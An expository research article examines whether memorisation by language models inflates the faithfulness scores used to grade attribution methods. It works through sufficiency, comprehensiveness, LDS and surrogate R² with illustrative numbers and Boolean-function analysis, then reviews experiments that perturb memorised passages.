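# Does memorisation by language models inflate the faithfulness scores of explanation methods?

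## Faithfulness scores and memorisation: the question

An attribution method scores each part of a language model's input, such as a token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit), a sentence or a document, for its influence on the model's output. People use these methods to check whether a chatbot's statement rests on the article in its prompt, or to find the line that an attacker planted in a document to steer the answer. Researchers have no known correct explanation to compare against, so they grade attribution methods with a faithfulness score, which measures how well an explanation matches the model's actual behaviour. They usually obtain it by hiding parts of the input and observing the output. The texts in these tests are mostly public, as are most of the texts that language models learn from, so a model may have memorised some of the answers. Such a model may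 react to missing text quite differently from one that has to find the answer in the input, and it is an open question whether this inflates the scores.

Suppose a model receives a passage that describes Newport County A.F.C. as a professional football club based in Newport, Wales, followed by a question about where the club has its headquarters. The model answers "Newport". An attribution method scores every token in the passage and ranks "County", "based" and "Newport" highest. To test that explanation, a researcher deletes those three tokens, leaves the question unchanged, and measures how much probability the model still assigns to its answer. A sharp drop means the tokens mattered. The researcher can also delete everything in the passage except those three tokens, to check whether they are enough to keep the probability high.

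The question contains the club's name, so a model that has read about British football could answer from memory. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, use an altered passage about the same club. It puts the headquarters in Ankara, Turkey, while the model's answer from memory is Newport, so a reply of "Ankara" shows that the model used the passage. They kept only cases in which passage and memory disagree, so that they could tell which one the model used. In a benchmark built from true text, the two usually agree, and the answer alone doesn't show where it came from.

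### How the scores work

Masking means deleting or replacing chosen parts of the input before running the model again. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways to do this: deleting tokens, replacing them with a special mask token, setting their internal vectors to zero, averaging the prediction over possible replacements, and blocking the model's attention to them.

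The researcher also has to choose a number to track. For a classifier, it is typically the probability of the label that the model chose on the full input. For generated text, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the original answer's successive tokens to get the probability that the model would produce that answer from the masked input. These products become tiny for long answers, so most work uses their logarithm. Some attribution methods also use this quantity to build the explanation itself. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores a prompt token by the log of the ratio of the response's probability given the whole prompt to its probability when that token could have been anything in the vocabulary.

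Write f(S) for the tracked number when the model sees only the parts of the input in S, and E for the parts that the explanation names. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, set out the two scores that most later work uses:

sufficiency = f(all) − f(E)

comprehensiveness = f(all) − f(all except E)

Sufficiency measures how far the model's output falls when only the tokens named by the explanation are kept, so a small value is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when those tokens are removed, so a large value is good. Either score can be negative if masking makes the model more confident.

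Most methods score every token, so someone has to choose a cut-off for which tokens count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues average over five cut-offs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also report scores for a random ranking, because both scores depend on the model as well as on the explanation. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, keeping only the top tokens from a random ranking lowered the model's probability for its prediction by 0.122 on average. Keeping the tokens favoured by the model's attention weights lowered it by the same amount, a result that would have looked respectable without the random baseline. Keeping the tokens ranked highest by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs on perturbed inputs, lowered it by only 0.014.

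Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, work mainly with sentences and generated answers. Their method removes random sets of sentences and fits a weighted sum to the results, and the weights serve as attribution scores. They grade it in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop is comprehensiveness on a log scale, with a fixed number k of top-scoring parts removed:

top-k drop = log p(all) − log p(all except the top k)

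The score measures how many times less likely the original answer becomes without the parts that the method ranks highest. A tenfold fall in probability counts the same whether the answer started out nearly certain or improbable.

The linear datamodelling score (LDS) takes in the whole ranking. The researcher draws m random masks, which leave the sets S₁ to Sₘ visible, and for each one adds up the attribution scores of the visible parts. Call that sum g(S). Then

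LDS = ρ[ f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ) ; g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ) ]

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. In plain terms, LDS is the extent to which the attribution scores put the masks in the right order, from most to least damaging. It takes no account of how large the damage is.

Surrogate R² is stricter, since it compares sizes. A surrogate is a simple substitute model, built from the explanation, that predicts the real model's output for any mask. If h(S) is its prediction and f̄ is the mean output over all masks,

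R² = 1 − Σ (h(S) − f(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²

This is the share of the variance in the model's output across random masks that the surrogate predicts. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *ProxySPEX* that SHAP, one of the most popular attribution methods, has done even worse, scoring below zero. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) call this number "faithfulness" in *SPEX* and estimate it on 10,000 random masks per input. Their surrogate includes interactions between words. In "Her acting never fails to impress", it can credit "never fails" as a pair, whereas methods that score words individually have to treat "never" and "fails" as two separate signs of praise.

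The denominator, divided by the number of masks, is the variance of the model's output under masking, which measures how much the output changes when parts of the input are removed. This variance doesn't depend on the explanation method, but memorisation could plausibly change it, and therefore change R².

### Four things called memorisation

Researchers use the word for at least four different things, and they do not all bear on explanation scores in the same way.

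The narrowest form of memorisation is verbatim reproduction of training text. The usual test prompts the model with the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. The model may not need many exact copies of a passage to memorise it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes work on "mosaic memory", in which a model patches a sequence together from partly overlapping versions in its training data.

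A model can also store a fact without storing any sentence that states it. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) test for this by training models on documents about invented events and then asking questions whose answers appear only in those documents. They found that verbatim recall and stored facts had different causes. When invented documents made up half or all of the training mix, the models seemed to memorise them and showed no observable period of generalisation, so the team used 5%. Bare structured lists of the facts improved question answering least, and varied documents improved it more. Stored facts are one form of in-weights knowledge, which is information that training has put into the model's parameters, as opposed to information in the prompt.

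Contamination is the presence of test items, or text close to them, in the training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) covers its best-known effect, inflated benchmark accuracy. This finding does not automatically apply to faithfulness scores. Accuracy compares the model's answer with the correct one, so having memorised the correct answers helps. A faithfulness score compares the model's outputs before and after masking, whether or not its answer is correct.

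Counterfactual memorisation is the change in a model's behaviour that comes from having trained on one particular item. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training document x as

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, and measured the share of next tokens that each model predicted correctly. A document's score is the average accuracy on it of models that trained on it, minus that of models that did not. A news story about a Texas student's suspension from school scored 0.28. A templated notice about stock options scored 0.04, because models learned the same text from near-copies elsewhere in the data,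 whether or not they trained on that notice.

This last definition is the cleanest causal statement of the four, but it can miss what matters for the Newport question. If thousands of pages place the club in Newport, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so mem(x) is close to zero for each page even though the model still has the fact. To find out whether stored knowledge alters an explanation's score, a researcher would want to remove the fact from all the pages.

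*Hubble* (2025) makes it easier to compare models that were trained on a given text with models that were not. It pairs standard models with matching models whose training data contains planted book passages, biographies and test sets, which correspond roughly to verbatim text, stored facts and contamination. It also shows that training on a text does not guarantee that a model will remember it. Retention depended on how often the planted text appeared relative to the size of the whole corpus, and models could forget text that appeared only early in training.

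### From a seen text to a high score

The worry can be put as an argument in three steps:

1. The model has seen the test material in training.
2. A few cues in the input are therefore enough to fix its output.
3. An explanation that names only a few tokens therefore scores well.

The model was likely trained on the material in many of this field's datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test on Wikipedia articles and news stories, and Kang and colleagues test on film reviews and Wikipedia questions. But the planted texts showed that a model doesn't necessarily memorise the text it was trained on, so each dataset needs its own check.

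The step from "seen" to "a few cues are enough" is much less secure, because it treats two kinds of recall as one. The argument requires cue-triggered recall, in which the model gives the memorised answer if one or a few particular tokens are present and fails without them. In context-independent recall, the model gives the memorised answer whichever parts of the passage are missing, perhaps because the question is enough by itself. No token in the passage is then a cue, so if an explanation singles out three of them, the answer does not depend on those tokens. *Beyond the Black Box* also mentions the hypothesis that memorised content is more sensitive to changes in the input than general knowledge is. If so, masking would tend to break recall, and the output might depend on many tokens instead of a few, which would fit neither kind of recall.

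Even if a few cues determine the output, that isn't evidence of memorisation, because many questions are answered by a single sentence, and a model that reads carefully will depend mostly on that sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a small number of sentences affected a typical statement, counting a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. In one example, 32 random masks were enough to fit a good surrogate for a context of 98 sentences. Butler and colleagues needed only about 200 terms, out of an enormous number of possible word combinations, to reproduce a film-review classifier's response to masking. Since ordinary reading also produces short explanations with high scores, the argument holds only if memorised material scores higher than comparable material that the model has to read.

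*Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) points out that a faithfulness score is meaningful only if the prediction is worth explaining. When a predicted token is not worth explaining, any explanation can pass as faithful, but none is informative. For example, a model that answers "Newport" from the question alone would give the same answer whichever three tokens of the passage were kept, so any explanation would score well on sufficiency. Testing a random ranking would expose the problem, because it would score just as well.

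Among published papers, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) comes closest to raising this concern. It separates the question of whether a passage's text contributes to the answer from the question of whether the knowledge in it does. Its example is a line of software documentation saying that a command works in version 1 of the pandas library. The line supports the model's answer, but if the model has already learned this fact, removing the line changes little and the attribution method gives it a low score. A user could then discard the evidence needed to check the answer.

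This complaint is about attribution scores that are too low, whereas the worry here is about faithfulness scores that are too high. The two are connected because Trinh and colleagues think the usual tests cannot detect this fault. The top-k drop and LDS work by removing text, like the methods they grade, so a method can give a supporting passage almost no attribution and still score well. Under Cohen-Wang and colleagues' definition, however, a score near zero is correct when the answer comes from pretraining, because the context should then get no attribution. Masking experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what an explanation is for.

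### Two meanings of "inflated"

A score could be inflated in the sense that it is wrong about this model on this input. Whether memorisation can cause that depends on what faithfulness means. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines it relative to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. The explanation must predict the effects of the interventions, which must be of a kind that the model's training prepared it for. By that standard, memorisation is not in itself a defect. If "County" and "Newport" trigger recall, an explanation that names them is true of the model, even if the model used little or none of the rest of the text.

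The score can go wrong at the second condition. Hase and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on single words and then explained by swapping each word for a mask token. The mask token never occurred in training, so the model's response to it depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights, and so does the explanation. The choice of mask also matters in practice. *ICE* (2026) compares attribution methods with random choices of tokens and finds that deletion gives higher faithfulness than the alternative operator on short film reviews, but lower faithfulness on long ones for most models. In 18 of 56 English configurations with deletion, the explanation did worse than chance.

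Memorisation can also make a faithfulness score wrong. A model might take "Newport" from the passage when the passage is there and recall it from memory when it is not. The masked run would then succeed for a different reason from the original run, and the sufficiency score would be good even though the answer came from memory rather than the surviving tokens. A good score also may not show where an answer came from. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) concludes that highlighted tokens can be highly faithful and still be poor indicators of whether a model used its context.

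A score can also be "inflated" in the sense that it is correct for the model and input tested but does not carry over to inputs the model has never seen. Someone who picks an attribution method for its results on Wikipedia questions might then use it on a company's contracts or this morning's news. If recall made the Wikipedia answers easier to explain, the published score is too high for the new task. If recall raises every method's score by the same amount, the ranking of methods still holds. But if it favours methods that name very few tokens, the user may choose the wrong method.

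The two meanings require different evidence. To check whether a score is wrong, a researcher can keep the model and input fixed and change the masks. Checking whether a score carries over requires comparing seen and unseen material of similar difficulty. The researcher must also define "unseen", because the question, the fact and the source document can each be new or old independently of the others. It therefore matters whether a well-known set of trivia questions such as TriviaQA can be treated as unseen.

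## What memorisation should do to each score in theory

Before comparing seen with unseen material, researchers need to decide what result would support the claim that memorisation inflates faithfulness scores. "Memorisation raises faithfulness scores" is too vague to test, because one score can rise while another falls on the same memorised item. The direction depends on whether the model recalls the answer no matter which parts of the passage remain, or only when a certain cue is visible.

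### Recall that does not need the passage

In a hypothetical example, a model answers two questions, each with its own passage. It has memorised the answer to one question, and the material behind the other was not in its training data. An attribution method selects three tokens in each passage, and a researcher records the probability of the model's answer under the usual masks. The numbers are illustrative.

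| What the model sees of the passage | Memorised item | Unseen item |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Only the three named tokens | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Everything except the three named tokens | 0.93 | 0.30 |

The memorised item shows context-independent recall, since the probability is 0.90 with the question alone. Keeping only the named tokens lowers the probability by 0.01 on the memorised item and 0.17 on the unseen one, so memorisation makes the method look better on sufficiency. It makes the method look worse on comprehensiveness, because removing the named tokens lowers the probability by 0.02 on the memorised item and 0.65 on the unseen one. The top-k drop, which is comprehensiveness on a log scale, is also worse on the memorised item, at 0.02 compared with 1.15 on the unseen one.

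Three random tokens do almost as well on the memorised item. If the probability is still 0.91 with only those tokens as input, the sufficiency loss is 0.04, which would look like a good score on most benchmarks.

Something similar happens in real data without memorisation. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested a classifier for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments that predicted "no attack" when it saw no text. Human annotators had highlighted nothing in one harmless comment, and this empty explanation had a sufficiency loss of only 0.029 and a comprehensiveness of zero. The classifier's bias towards one class caused these scores, but the arithmetic is the same as for the memorised question.

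Their remedy is to measure both scores against the no-context baseline, the model's output when all the context is missing. In the notation used so far, with f(none) for that baseline,

rescaled sufficiency = [f(E) − f(none)] / [f(all) − f(none)]

rescaled comprehensiveness = [f(all) − f(all except E)] / [f(all) − f(none)]

For both rescaled scores, higher is better and 1 is the usual maximum. Rescaled sufficiency is the share of the passage's total effect that the named tokens can restore by themselves. It is 0.8 for both the memorised item (0.04/0.05) and the unseen item (0.68/0.85), so the memorised item's apparent advantage came entirely from its high baseline. Rescaled comprehensiveness is 0.4 for the memorised item and 0.76 for the unseen one. Rescaling therefore reduces the memorised item's penalty from a factor of more than thirty to about two.

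Rescaling changed the conclusions in the Wikipedia data too. Carton and colleagues found that the explanations for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty input, although their raw sufficiency had looked high. But rescaling also makes the score more sensitive to measurement error. An error of 0.01 in measuring f(E) changes rescaled sufficiency by 0.2 on the memorised item and by about 0.01 on the unseen one.

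A random baseline works best after this rescaling. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) rescales the scores and then divides them by the scores of random tokens, so that anything above 1 is better than chance. On the memorised item, the random tokens have a rescaled sufficiency of 0.2 and the named tokens have 0.8, a ratio of 4. Without the rescaling, the ratio of one minus the loss would be 0.99/0.96, or 1.03, and the method would look hardly better than chance.

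The no-context baseline can also measure memorisation. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats the model's confidence given only the question as memorisation, and the change when the passage is added as in-context reasoning. The paper measures confidence in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. On that scale, the passage raises confidence in the memorised answer by 0.7 and in the unseen one by 5.1.

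This subtraction does not remove the effect of a memory triggered by a name in the passage. The memory appears only when the passage does, so its effect is counted as the passage's. Lou and colleagues have a further category for effects that change when an irrelevant sentence, such as "John likes singing", is added to the prompt, but a correct memory triggered by a relevant name need not fall into it. A low no-context baseline therefore rules out recall that occurs without the passage, but not recall triggered by a cue in it.

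Whether recall looks context-independent or cue-triggered also depends on what the masks cover. For their Wikipedia questions, Kang and colleagues mask only the sentences of the articles. If the club's name in the question triggers the model's recall of Newport, masking the article will not disturb that recall, so it will look context-independent. Masking words in the question as well would show that the same recall is cue-triggered.

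### Recall that needs one cue

Suppose the model answers correctly with probability 0.95 if the token "County" is visible and 0.10 if it is missing, and that nothing else in the passage matters. An explanation that names "County" has a sufficiency loss of zero and a comprehensiveness of 0.85, the best possible values for this model. A surrogate that adds 0.85 when the token is visible predicts every masked output exactly, so its R² and LDS are both 1.

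Attribution methods should easily find the token. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) showed in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that if a model only checks whether one word is present, LIME's weights converge to one for that word and zero for every other word as the number of masked samples grows.

People who worry that memorisation inflates faithfulness scores have this case in mind, and they are right about the direction of the effect. If the model usually has to combine many parts of the passage to answer unseen items, items it recalls from a single cue will score better than unseen items on all the common measures.

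### Recall that needs several cues together

The prediction changes when recall needs two or more cues jointly. For example, the model might recall a fact only when it sees both "Newport" and "County", because "Newport" alone could refer to many towns and "County" alone to many clubs. Recall is then an AND function, which is 1 if all its inputs are present and 0 otherwise. An additive surrogate, which gives each token its own weight and sums them, cannot reproduce this function. Its error can be calculated exactly from the Fourier expansion.

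A Fourier expansion rewrites a complicated function as a sum of simple standard pieces. For sound, the pieces are pure tones. For masks, each part i of the input has a switch zᵢ, which is +1 if the part is visible and −1 if it is missing, and the pieces are products of these switches, such as z₁ or z₁z₂. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, a set of lecture notes, proves that every function of the switches equals exactly one weighted sum of such products. He also proves two facts that make the expansion useful when every part has an independent 50% chance of being visible:

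- The weight on the constant term is the function's average.
- The variance of the function is the sum of the squares of all the other weights.

The variance therefore splits into separate contributions, one from each piece. To expand the AND function, note that (1 + zᵢ)/2 is 1 when part i is visible and 0 when it is missing. For two cues,

AND = (1 + z₁)/2 × (1 + z₂)/2 = ¼ + ¼z₁ + ¼z₂ + ¼z₁z₂

Each of the three non-constant terms contributes (¼)² = 1/16 to the variance, for a total of 3/16. An additive surrogate can use z₁ and z₂ but has no term for their product, z₁z₂. Marichal and Mathonet (2012) show in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* that the best approximation with terms up to a given size keeps those terms of the expansion, with their weights unchanged, and drops the rest. The best additive surrogate therefore captures a variance of 2/16 out of 3/16,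 so its R² is 2/3.

The surrogate is ¼ + ¼z₁ + ¼z₂, so it predicts 0.75 when both cues are visible, 0.25 when one is, and −0.25 when neither is. The true values are 1, 0 and 0, so the surrogate is off by 0.25 under every mask. No other weights do better overall.

With m cues, multiplying out the brackets gives 2^m terms, each with weight 1/2^m. One is the constant, m of them involve a single cue, and the rest are products that an additive surrogate cannot use. All the weights are equal, so the share of the variance that the surrogate captures is the number of single-cue terms divided by the number of non-constant terms:

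R² = m / (2^m − 1)

| Cues needed together | Share of masks that leave all cues visible | Variance of the AND function | Best additive R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The values in the R² column hold for any pair of output levels, such as 0 and 1 or 0.10 and 0.95, and for log-probability as well as probability, because the output takes only two values in each case. LDS falls more slowly than R² because it depends only on the order of the masks. With equal weight on each cue, LDS is 0.82 for two cues and 0.61 for three.

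The weights shrink along with the fit. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that the weights of the best additive fit over all masks are the Banzhaf values, a quantity from voting theory. A part's Banzhaf value is the average change in output when that part is added to a random selection of the others. A cue that acts alone has a value of 1, but when four cues must be present together, each has a value of 1/8, because adding one changes the output only when the other three are already there.

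Joint recall should lower a surrogate's score less if the surrogate includes interactions. With four cues, a surrogate that can also use pairs reaches 10/15, or 0.67, and one that can use all combinations reaches 1. Joint recall should therefore widen the gap between additive methods and methods such as SPEX, while one-cue recall should close it. Butler and colleagues report that additive surrogates stop improving where interactions matter, but ordinary reading can involve interactions too, so the gap alone is not evidence of memorisation.

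When recall depends on four cues jointly, an explanation that includes all four still scores perfectly on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If the cut-off allows only three tokens, sufficiency is as poor as it would be with no cues, because recall needs all four. Comprehensiveness remains perfect, because removing any one of the cues prevents recall.

Alternative cues have the opposite effect. If a passage contains four cues and any one is enough for recall, recall is an OR function of the cues. Its best additive R² is again 0.27, because OR is the mirror image of AND with visible and missing swapped. An explanation with just one of the cues achieves perfect sufficiency, but one with three of the four gets a comprehensiveness of zero because the fourth still triggers the answer. With many alternative cues, the model recalls the answer under nearly every mask, so its behaviour approaches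 context-independent recall.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show the same asymmetry in two toy models with four inputs each. They remove the inputs one by one and average the fall from the original output over all the steps. In both models, one pair of inputs contributes 0.7 to the output and the other pair contributes 0.3. When a pair contributes only if both its inputs are present (AND), the highest attainable comprehensiveness is 0.925 and the lowest sufficiency loss is 0.65. When either input is enough (OR), the values are 0.6 and 0.325. No explanation method could get the same pair of scores on both models.

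The masking rate matters as well. Marichal and Mathonet also give the expansion for parts that remain visible with a probability p other than one half. Applied to the AND function, it yields

R² = m p^(m−1) (1 − p) / (1 − p^m)

At p = 0.5 this reduces to the earlier formula. If the masks leave 90% of the parts visible, the additive R² for four joint cues is 0.85, compared with 0.27 at p = 0.5. Light masks seldom remove two cues at once, so the surrogate looks accurate because it is rarely tested on the effect of losing two. Two published experiments could therefore report different R² values because their masking rates differ, even if the kind of recall is the same in both.

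### Flat outputs and the noise ceiling

Context-independent recall affects R² through the denominator. A surrogate can predict only the systematic part of the model's response to masking, and there is always a remainder. This remainder includes rounding error, sampling error if the researcher estimates probabilities from sampled answers, and the model's erratic response to garbled text, which is repeatable but follows no pattern that a small surrogate could represent.

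Let V be the variance of the systematic part and s² the variance of the noise, and suppose that the two are unrelated. The total variance is V + s². Even a surrogate that captures the systematic part perfectly leaves s² unexplained, so

R² ≤ V / (V + s²)

If s² = 0.0025, noise typically moves the probability by about 0.05. The ceiling is then 0.94 at V = 0.04, but only 0.5 at V = 0.0025, where even the best possible explanation would seem to account for only half of the model's behaviour. If the outputs for the memorised item from the start of this section stay between 0.90 and 0.95, V cannot exceed 0.000625, and the ceiling is at most 0.2.

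R² falls further for an imperfect surrogate than for a perfect one. Suppose a surrogate's mean squared error is 0.005 on both of two inputs. Its R² is 0.88 on the input with V = 0.04 and 0 on the input with V = 0.0025. LDS also falls, but by less. The ordinary correlation between a perfect surrogate and the noisy output is the square root of the R² ceiling, which is 0.97 for the first input and 0.71 for the second, and rank correlations tend to behave similarly.

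Flat outputs therefore lower R², whereas the worry is that memorisation raises it. Kang and colleagues report R² averaged over inputs, so every item the model can answer without the passage tends to pull the average down.

High output variance under masking is evidence against context-independent recall, which by definition gives nearly the same output under every mask, but it is not evidence against cue-triggered recall. A single cue is visible in half of all uniform random masks, so the output splits evenly between its two levels, which gives the largest variance possible for those levels.

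Low variance is also ambiguous, because it can occur both when recall doesn't depend on the context and when recall needs many cues together. If recall needs ten cues, for example, only one uniform mask in 1,024 leaves them all visible, so the output is almost always low. The mean output is more useful than the variance here because it distinguishes the two cases. It stays near its value on the full input when recall is context-independent, and near the no-context baseline when recall needs many cues together.

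### Few interactions without memorisation

Ordinary reading also produces short explanations with high scores, and there is a mathematical reason, independent of memorisation, to expect this.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, start from a definition of an interaction. Let u(S) be the output with the parts in S visible, minus the output with nothing visible. For two parts, the interaction is

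I({1,2}) = u({1,2}) − u({1}) − u({2})

or whatever the pair adds beyond its members. For larger sets they subtract the contributions of all the smaller combinations in the same manner. The interactions add up exactly to the model's output under any mask. With n parts there are 2^n of them, and the theorem gives conditions under which few are large:

1. No interaction involves more than M parts, for some M smaller than n.
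2. The average output does not fall as more parts become visible. This concerns the average over all masks that leave the same number of parts visible, so individual parts may still lower the output.
3. The average output declines gradually as parts disappear. With m′ parts visible instead of m, the average of u is at least (m′/m)^p times as large, for some positive constant p.

Under these conditions, the number of interactions of a given size whose strength exceeds a threshold τ grows at most roughly as n^(p+δ)/(τ|η|), where δ is a correction term and η is the share of the interactions' total strength that remains after positive and negative effects cancel. In most cases this bound is far below the number of possible combinations. If the effects cancel almost completely, η is close to zero and the bound becomes weak.

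A model that degrades smoothly as its input is removed cannot depend on a huge number of separate word combinations. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the task, because a model that must handle incomplete inputs has to behave this way, whatever its architecture.

They checked the conditions on three language models from 2022 and 2023, using 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and treating ten words in each sentence as the parts that could be masked. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. The resulting bounds averaged between 184 and 293 interactions out of a possible 1,024. These bounds are not very tight, but the actual counts were lower. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which these models had probably read, so the language experiments don't rule out a contribution from memory. But the proof doesn't depend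 on any assumption about training data, and a small network they trained on a table of numerical features, with no pretraining text to recall, also had few strong interactions.

The conditions do not distinguish reading from recall. If a model simply adds up evidence from across the passage, its average output is proportional to the number of visible parts, so p = 1. A model that recalls the answer from one cue also gives p = 1, because the cue is visible in m/n of the masks that leave m of the n parts visible, which makes the average output proportional to m. The measured values of p are compatible with both kinds of model. Ren and colleagues list separating memorisation from logical reasoning among the problems their theory has not yet solved.

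Other kinds of recall fit the theorem badly. When recall needs several cues together, a single visible part of the input has no effect, so the third condition fails even though the whole response is one interaction. Recall from many alternative cues is one of the listed exceptions, because an OR of m cues decomposes into 2^m − 1 AND interactions of equal strength.

Noise is another exception, and it matters most for context-independent recall. The formula for an interaction among k parts combines 2^k outputs, so its noise variance grows by about that factor. In the experiments, an interaction counted as strong if it was at least a twentieth as strong as the largest one for the same input. When the output barely responds to the passage, the largest interaction may itself be noise, in which case dozens of others will pass the threshold. A heavily memorised item could then appear to need more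 interactions than an unseen one. The Fourier expansion avoids this amplification, which is why Kang and colleagues chose it for SPEX.

Researchers in this line of work tend to associate memorisation with complexity, whereas the worry about inflated scores assumes that it involves a few simple cues. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* that the interactions two language models share are mostly simple, while those found in only one involve more words and largely cancel out. They interpret the complex, unshared interactions as overfitting. This doesn't settle how models recall facts, because two models can learn the same fact and the same simple cue for it from thousands of web pages.

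### If the model used one cue, the explanation is correct

In cue-triggered recall, an explanation that reports the one cue the model used deserves its high score, because it predicts what the model will do under every mask.

The reply does not extend to context-independent recall, where the raw sufficiency score really is too generous and the no-context baseline exposes it.

Even when a method explains one-cue recall correctly, its score is not necessarily a fair measure of the method. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that take the same four inputs. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second puts 0.7 on a single input. The correct attributions for a linear model are its weights, so both explanations are perfect. Yet the first model gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency loss of 0.50, while the second gets 0.90 and 0.35. The second model's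 scores are better only because it relies on fewer inputs. A benchmark full of one-cue items would raise a method's scores in the same way, without the method being any better.

Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the inputs could achieve on that model and input. Both perfect explanations then score 1 on comprehensiveness, and the advantage of the concentrated model disappears. The correction can be large. On one dataset, the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one real model and 0.8 for another. Finding the exact limits requires trying every ordering, which is feasible only for very short texts, so they use an approximate search for longer ones. As with the no-context baseline, the rescaled score becomes unstable when the output is flat, because the two limits are then close together.

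One-cue items can also hide differences between methods, because the best additive surrogate and a surrogate with interactions both reach an R² of 1 on them. On documents that require the model to combine three facts, the additive surrogate's R² can fall to 0.43, while the R² of the surrogate with interactions may stay near 1.

The defender's reply also points to a limit of sufficiency, comprehensiveness, LDS and R², which all use only the model's outputs under different masks. Suppose one model finds "Newport" by reading a single sentence, and another remembers it on seeing the same sentence. If their probabilities agree under every mask, every explanation will score the same on both. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to change something other than the masks, such as the passage's content or what the model learned in training.

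## Perturbing memorised text: how many tokens trigger recall

The worry about inflated scores depends on the claim that a few cues in the input determine a memorised answer. Researchers can test this claim by taking passages that meet the usual criterion for verbatim memorisation, altering the opening used as the prompt, and checking whether the model still recites the rest.

Removing a token from a memorised passage shows whether recall depends on it, and keeping only that token shows whether it is enough to trigger recall.

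| What fixes the continuation | One cue removed | Only one cue kept |
|---|---|---|
| A single cue | Recall fails | Recall works |
| Several cues, all needed together | Recall fails | Recall fails |
| Several cues, any of which is enough | Recall works | Recall works |
| Nothing in the altered text | Recall works | Recall works |

Removing only single tokens therefore cannot show whether recall depends on one cue or on several together. It also cannot show whether any one of several cues is enough to trigger recall or whether recall ignores the altered text, because these cases differ only when all the cues are missing at once.

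### Replacing one token at a time

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text and code. They took 13,450 passages of 100 tokens from the Pile, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and had it generate the next 50 by always choosing the most probable token. The model reproduced all 50 remaining tokens of 442 passages, which they classed as memorised. Their non-memorised group contained the 12,422 passages where the model made a mistake within the first eleven tokens it generated.

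They then replaced each prefix token in turn with a random one and counted how many tokens of the continuation stayed the same before the first difference. In a newsletter sign-up notice, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation, cut this count from 50 to 5. In other memorised passages, replacing any of a few distinctive tokens, some early in the prefix, also stopped the model from reciting most of the continuation.

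This is the best-known evidence that recall depends on a few tokens, but it shows only that "email" was necessary for recall, not that it was sufficient. The word appears on so many web pages that it could hardly identify this notice by itself. The count also exaggerates how abruptly recall fails. If a replacement lowers the memorised token's probability from 51% to 48% and another token overtakes it, everything after that point counts as lost, while a faithfulness score based on probability would barely change.

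On average, however, replacing a token disturbed memorised continuations less than non-memorised ones, across 50 passages of each kind. This is evidence against the hypothesis that memorised content is generally more sensitive to changes in the input. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that a non-memorised continuation has many equally likely alternatives, so a small change can easily lead the model to produce one of them instead.

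Stoehr and colleagues also found an attention head, a part of the network that draws information from earlier tokens, that may help to pick out the cues. This head, in a low layer, put most of its attention weight on the rarest words in the prefix. Its attention had a correlation of −0.97 with token frequency in the corpus. They speculate that the model identifies a passage by a "bag of its rare words". If so, recall would depend on several words, and it would still be unclear how many can be missing before the match fails.

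Rare tokens also matter during training. *ExpShield* (2024), which proposes a method for protecting text, removed from its training texts the 40% of tokens that were hardest for a general model to predict. An attack that guesses whether a text was in the training data then scored 0.56, compared with 0.68 when the same share of tokens was removed at random (chance is 0.5). The paper calls the hard-to-predict tokens "memorization triggers", but its experiment shows which tokens help a model store a text, not which ones a prompt must contain for the model to recall it.

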